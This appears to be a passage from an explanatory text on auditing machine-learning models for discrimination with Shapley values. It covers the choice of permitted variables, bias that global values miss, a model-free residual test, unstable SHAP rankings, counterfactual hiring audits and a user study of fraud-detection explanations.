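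The test depends heavily on the choice of permitted variables. Suppose the university discourages women from applying to the easier department, or gives fewer places to the department that women prefer. All the resulting disadvantage passes through department, so gender still gets zero. If gender completely determined the department, gender would get zero under any admissions rule. To see how much the conclusion depends on accepting department as a fair reason, the auditor can repeat the calculation with gender first, which also counts its influence through department. In the census network, this kind of change gave sex the largest value of any feature.

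Leaving out a permitted variable causes the opposite error. If test scores differed between men and women and the auditor listed only department as permitted, gender would get credit for the scores in every ordering where it came before them.

Global values can also miss a model's bias, because they measure contributions to accuracy. If a model favours men although men and women in the same department are equally likely to succeed, knowing an applicant's gender brings the prediction closer to the true outcome for some people and further from it for others. These effects cancel, so the global value of gender is zero. The admissions test avoids this problem because the historical decisions were themselves biased. An auditor can avoid it by averaging the individual values separately for men and women.

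Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that doesn't need Shapley values. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that task-relevant features explain, then measures any remaining association between the two. It needs only the features and the final ranking, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. It also misses bias in the features that the auditor accepts as relevant.

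### Evidence from audits and users

Unstable training is also a problem for audits that rank features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that looking for proxy discrimination in a single model's SHAP ranking amounts to a coin flip if the features are collinear. This is a serious objection to using one model as evidence about a company's methods, but it is less serious for an audit of a particular model already in use, because that model's marginal Shapley values still describe which inputs it responds to.

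*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a more direct method for individual decisions. It separates proxies for protected attributes from legitimate qualifications, changes the proxies and checks whether the decision changes. In its evaluation, attribution size alone did not identify which decisions changed. This is plausible because a proxy with a large attribution may not affect the outcome for a strong candidate, while one with a small attribution can decide a borderline case. Someone must still judge which features are proxies and which are qualifications.

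There is little evidence about how people interpret credit for proxies. In their fraud-detection study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included marginal and conditional values but left out causal and manifold-restricted ones, which they considered impractical for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Conditional explanations spread credit over more features than any other variant in the study. Participants were less confident when the credit was concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The researchers measured accuracy, speed, confidence and clarity, but not whether participants interpreted credit for a correlated feature as a sign that the model used it.
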